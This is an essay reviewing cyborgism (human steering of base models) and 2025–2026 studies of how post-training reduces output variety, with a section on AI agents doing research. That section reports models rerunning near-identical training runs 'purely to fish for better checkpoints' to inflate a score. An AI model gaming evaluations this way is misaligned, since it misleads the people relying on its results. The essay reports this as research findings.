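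The machine-learning researcher David Krueger raised what he considered the most fundamental objection: nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. The reply was that finding out how to keep the human in control is the whole point of the agenda. That is a fair research goal, but it amounts to admitting that the method has not been shown to be safe. janus's story about the Loom manual illustrates the problem. janus had steered towards a revelation of some kind, but had not chosen the premise and had not expected a manual. Choosing among continuations gives a person control only over how they differ. If they all share an assumption, picking the best one doesn't remove it, and a reader who never sees an alternative may not notice it. A base model allows more control than a collapsed model because its continuations have less in common.

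Kees and janus were most worried that their tools would speed up AI development in general. They considered avoiding public demonstrations, making tools that are hard to use without training, and keeping the best ones secret, but expected these barriers to work less well the more useful the tools were. They also saw that people would be tempted to record the human's choices and train a model to make them. A log of which continuations a user preferred closely resembles the comparisons OpenAI used to build its reward models, so a successful cyborg would produce good training data for the kind of agent the method is meant to avoid.

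The method can also be psychologically difficult for its users. A reader who had worked in a similar way, using version control software to track the branches, described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text. They warned about lost sleep and about models that keep extending a negative train of thought. janus had experienced the same blurring and had designed interfaces to encourage it, but found that seeing many continuations at once helped because it showed how arbitrary each one was. janus thought only psychologically resilient people should use the method.

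### Which base models people can use

After code-davinci-002, OpenAI offered its GPT-4 base model only to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the risks and effects of AI. janus evidently had access, since janus's later LessWrong comments describe results from it. In one comment, janus wrote that base models can make original jokes, and so can every chat model janus had ever encountered. According to janus, the trick is to start a silly conversation instead of asking for an original joke. This makes the narrowing seem less absolute and more dependent on the prompt than it does in *Cyborgism*.

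Researchers moved towards using base models and chat models together. The AI Safety Camp team generated branches with code-davinci-002 and refined the promising ones with ChatGPT. In July 2024, Nicholas Kees (2024) released *Pantheon Interface*, a tool from the cyborgism project in which the user types out thoughts one at a time while AI characters called daemons read and respond. A base model suggests what the user might write next, and a button sends the current text to a chat model as an instruction. This partly reverses the roles in Loom, because the human writes the main text and the models interject.

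According to iter.ca's *Getting chat-tuned models to act kinda like base models*, none of the leading laboratories lets the public use its best base models. Open models are the alternative, but those labelled "base" aren't always trained only on existing text. VentureBeat notes that developers typically add instruction data late in pretraining. One large exception is Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, an open model that has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. According to its model card, the company saved this version after 10 trillion tokens of training, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The ordinary base version was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so a user who wants a pure base model gets one with less training. Comparing it with the best chat models also means comparing different generations of model, and the gap in average quality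 may well outweigh the extra variety.

janus has also reported that post-trained models such as Claude can fall back into behaving like base models if someone prompts them in the right way. One method puts an uncharacteristic text into the model's own turn, so that it continues as if it had written the text itself. This can produce better prose in a user's own style. It is harder to know whether the variety comes back too, because a chat model that imitates a base model could sound looser and still have only a few favorite outputs. janus's random integers would be a good test.

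### The forecast about agents

By 2026, agents could do far more than the narrow tasks that Kees and janus had expected of unrepaired models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits and extra money for GPUs. It surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the agent's results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

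Both human reviewers found that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, but the agents abandoned the more ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, along with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The sample is tiny, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but the agents failed mostly at deciding what to pursue and when to give up, which are decisions that cyborgism leaves to the human.

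*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". They were selecting among attempts with no real variety, so the best attempt was only the luckiest. Newer models that already knew the human method still could not fully match it, so having the right idea was not enough.

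These results are a good argument for keeping a person in charge of the choices in open-ended machine-learning research. They are a much weaker argument for using base models. Neither team tried them, and more ideas would not have fixed the weak tests or poor execution.

Researchers have been able to benefit from agents for longer than Kees and janus feared, since agents now do the engineering for whole projects but people still have to direct the research. People still disagree about how close these agents are to dangerous ones, and the remaining gap may not last. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the best models an average score of 65% on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation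 group METR, that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

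## 2025 and 2026: controlled tests of base and post-trained models

janus had compared davinci with a model that OpenAI probably made from a different base, on prompts that janus picked by hand. Open models allow a cleaner comparison, because anyone can download a base model along with the post-trained versions made from it and run the same prompts on all of them thousands of times. Researchers who did this in 2025 and 2026 confirmed that post-training usually reduces variety. They often found the largest loss in supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training that text-davinci-002 had, but they disagree about how much of the sameness was already in the base model.

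### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta made one of them, Llama-Instruct, and the other three follow an open recipe called Tulu 3. Tulu-SFT had only supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and Tulu-Full added reinforcement learning to both.

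West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. All the post-trained versions exaggerated this preference, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. The bias remained when West and Potts used temperature to account for the difference in entropy. Unlike in janus's test, the base model and its post-trained versions had the same favorite number.

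When asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models covered the range more evenly, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers have no repeats only about once in 650 tries, and most often have three. The base models also most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained model most often produced none.

West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. The opponent was a program that had access to the models' probabilities and always countered the most likely move. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

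| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | +71 |
| Base | −15 | +51 |
| Tulu-SFT | −21 | +6 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu-Full | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often are. These results are clear but have limited practical importance, because a model that needs a random number can generate one with a line of Python.

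The poems are closer to what cyborgism needs. The 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, paid raters compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five per model, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate comparisons. The base model's poems were rated most original on all four topics, most pleasant on none and best overall on one. Its winning coffee poem opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine".

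The rankings for originality and preference had a correlation of −0.08, so training a model on what raters prefer would do little to encourage originality. But the contest was small, with each poem appearing in only about eight comparisons per quality. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, so someone looking for an unusual poem would do well with the base model but would have to read many that most people like less.

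### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied a model's outputs were after each stage of training. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and intermediate versions. They tested the base model and 12 post-trained versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, drawing 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

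Their main measure uses embeddings, as Gwern Branwen had proposed in 2023. The cosine distance between the embeddings of two outputs, taken as vectors a and b, is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Variety is the average distance over all 120 pairs of outputs. This captures changes in meaning that a count of different words would miss. On story prompts, the Think model's wording became much more varied than the base model's, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. It was telling similar stories in different words. However, a story that wanders off the subject also raises the score.

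The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models were made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without fine-tuning it first. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
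| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), but learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

as the model's own implied reward for an answer y, where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before DPO and β has the same role as in RLHF. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training therefore raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO took little from the Think line, probably because fine-tuning had already removed most of what it could take.

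The 93% doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety, because Olmo's reinforcement learning mostly used rewards that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, instead of a model of human ratings. The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because the training changed them so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

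The two fine-tuned lines are also not independent, because Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT. Its smaller loss of variety means a second round of fine-tuning restored some of what the first had removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think-SFT was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two models, while the Instruct data came from more sources. That is plausible, but nobody knows how the Instruct data would have affected a fresh base model. Both lines were also trained on other models' outputs, so the study cannot show whether training only on human-written answers would have caused the same loss.

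The size of the loss depends on the model and on how variety is measured. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested an older model, Mistral-7B, before fine-tuning, after SFT and after DPO, sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions at each stage. The average number of distinct answers per question fell only from 9.3 to 8.6 after SFT and to 8.0 after DPO. The paper attributes the worst cases, in which all ten answers were effectively the same, to DPO, but the number of such questions rose only from about three to eight.

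Some of the variety that Olmo lost came from wrong answers, which fits Paul Christiano's argument that an assistant ought to give the best answer every time. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of coding problems, compared with 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. The lost errors had little value, but variety among attempts can help even when a problem has one right answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on the school mathematics problems by 24 points, but raised Think's by only 0.4.

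### Does fine-tuning create the sameness or reveal it?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness is already in the base model and that fine-tuning brings it out. They tested this with metaphors, which are easy to count. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the test topics. Then they asked it for 100 metaphors each about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five topics, one image was clearly the most common, though none of these images had appeared in the 30 training metaphors.

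They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and repeated the experiment:

- If the new metaphor used the model's favorite image for that topic, the image's share rose to between 48% and 92%.
- If it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1–12%.
- If it used something implausible, the model ignored it. After training on "Time is a sandwich", the model still wrote that time is a river 48% of the time.

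The sandwich caught on only when the same example appeared five to seven times.

Fortier and colleagues also prompted base models directly. When the prompt introduced a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, it compared time to a river in 87% of its responses. Olmo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85%. Time was the most extreme topic. Llama's most common metaphor for language, a bridge, appeared in only 21% of responses.

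This fits janus's description of a base model as a simulator. An assistant's cheerful opening indicates what sort of text should follow, and recent training data probably include a lot of chatbot output. The model would then be copying the sameness of the assistant it imitates, and a different prompt would avoid it, much as a Python session restored the even spread of random integers. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data, so the river could have come from human writing or from ChatGPT.

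Karouzos and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on text from more sources, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied data would solve the problem. Their findings are easier to reconcile than these conclusions. Fortier and colleagues changed a few examples in about a thousand and looked at which image became most common. Karouzos and colleagues looked at how much variety was left after training on millions of examples. The base model's preferences could determine which answer is most common, while the fine-tuning data determine how completely it displaces the others.

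Fine-tuning can introduce a new favorite, however: less than 1% of the training examples were enough to make the sandwich one. Neither team fine-tuned copies of one base model on narrow and broad datasets of equal size, which would be the best test.

Other evidence supports a large role for the fine-tuning data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that the more closely a model fits its fine-tuning data, the less its stories vary, and that adding more examples reduces variety further. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, story variety increased with model size in base models but decreased in post-trained ones. If this trend continues, tests on small models underestimate the gap between the base and post-trained versions of the largest models.

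*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found that post-trained models favor certain words in stories, and that the frequency of these words in training data doesn't easily explain why. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four post-trained models with prompts such as "Write a story". Half the stories had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. The name appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with about 3 in published fiction and 53 in the stories used for Olmo 3's post-training. Only 3.8% of the Olmo 3 stories contained any of the 11 words that dominated the models' output, though the share was higher in the DPO and reinforcement learning data than in the SFT data.

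Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from the fan fiction and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. They have not tested this. They also didn't sample any base models, so they can't rule out that the preference for lighthouses was already present before post-training.

### Variety and quality

For generating ideas, the lost variety matters only if some of it was good. Post-training removed 63% of the variety in Olmo's stories, but the post-trained stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. At that rate, a reader would need at least 23 base-model stories for an even chance of finding one that the judge prefers to a single post-trained story. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was itself post-trained and may favor a familiar style. When people judged the Llama poems, the base model also usually lost on preference,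 but by a smaller margin.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed counting variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard. Their simplest measure is the number of different valid outputs divided by the total number of outputs. A program is valid if it runs without errors on all the test inputs and returns something each time. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results. For stories, which have no such test, a model judges both quality and similarity.

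In an invented example, each model writes 32 programs. Eight of the base model's programs work, and they do seven different things, so it scores 7/32, or 0.22. The post-trained model writes 28 working programs that do 14 different things, so it scores 14/32, or 0.44. Its working programs are more repetitive, but it still produces twice as many different ones.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama models. Models trained on preferences, by DPO or reinforcement learning, scored higher than both base and SFT models in code and creative writing. Among valid programs, the preference-trained models generally repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. These results are good evidence against using a base model merely to get many acceptable outputs. They are weaker evidence against using one to find a single exceptional idea, because a program that runs without errors need not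 be interesting, and the best output adds nothing extra to the score.

### Combining the two, or restoring what was lost

A user does not have to choose one model for the whole text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switch between a base model and its post-trained version while writing. Their best method works like this:

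1. If the post-trained model's likeliest next token is punctuation or formatting, the post-trained model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model gives no token a probability above a chosen threshold, the base model writes the next token. Its uncertainty suggests that the text could reasonably go several ways.
3. In all other cases, the post-trained model continues.

Raising the threshold makes the base model generate more of the text. Its share is largest near the beginning, where the text can continue in more ways. Generation switches from one model to the other only between words.

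With Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models, this method improved a combined score for variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that needed no retraining. On a benchmark for varied answers, four expert annotators rated the quality of its output at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the post-trained Llama model, and judged its output more creative on 80% of the prompts. On ordinary user requests, the quality ratings were closer, at 3.83 against 3.44, and the annotators judged its output more creative on 62% of the prompts. Combining two post-trained models in the same way brought very little improvement, so the base model contributed to the gains.

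The human comparison may make the method look better than it is, because the annotators may not have seen the post-trained model at its best. Wang and colleagues matched the two systems at automatic quality scores of about 5.9, but the post-trained model had scored 7.6 at its default settings in a preliminary test. The method also tends to stop in the middle of an answer when the threshold is high.

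Other methods change the training. Springer and colleagues label pretraining documents with short descriptions of their content, so that the model learns to choose a subject before it writes. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to answer without changing how it chooses a subject. On stories, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model.

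*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) starts from Qwen3-8B, a model that is already post-trained. It prompts the model in several numbered roles and rewards each answer for differing from the others, provided the answer is good enough. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the retrained model gave 40 different ones, up from 18. It also did better on general tests. If these results extend to harder tasks, people could get much of the variety they want without going back to a base model.

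Some of that variety may already be available. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models and concluded that models prone to repetition can still write novel poems, especially in response to rare or unusual prompts. Someone still has to find those poems among the repetitive ones. Springer and colleagues found that asking a post-trained model for several different stories at once increased variety but did not close the gap with base models.

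### Research ideas

Cyborgism also depends on a model following lines of thought that it would not produce by default. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. With more training, the models became worse at arguing the other side even when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer belonged to that side. This gives some support to the complaint in *Cyborgism* that post-training confines a model to one character's preferences. However, the training was deliberately one-sided, and brief training in recognizing the two sides restored much of the lost ability.

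*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies the argument directly to science. The people who rate a model's answers know the same literature the model learned from, so training on their preferences should favor hypotheses that agree with that literature. The worry is reasonable, but the paper doesn't support it with a comparison to base models.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether base models produce better research ideas than their post-trained versions. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* examines variety in more than 300,000 research ideas, but they all come from post-trained models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In a fair test of cyborgism, researchers would spend equal time with a base model and its post-trained version, and could steer and select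 as janus did. Other experts would then rate the ideas the researchers kept, without knowing which model was used for each.
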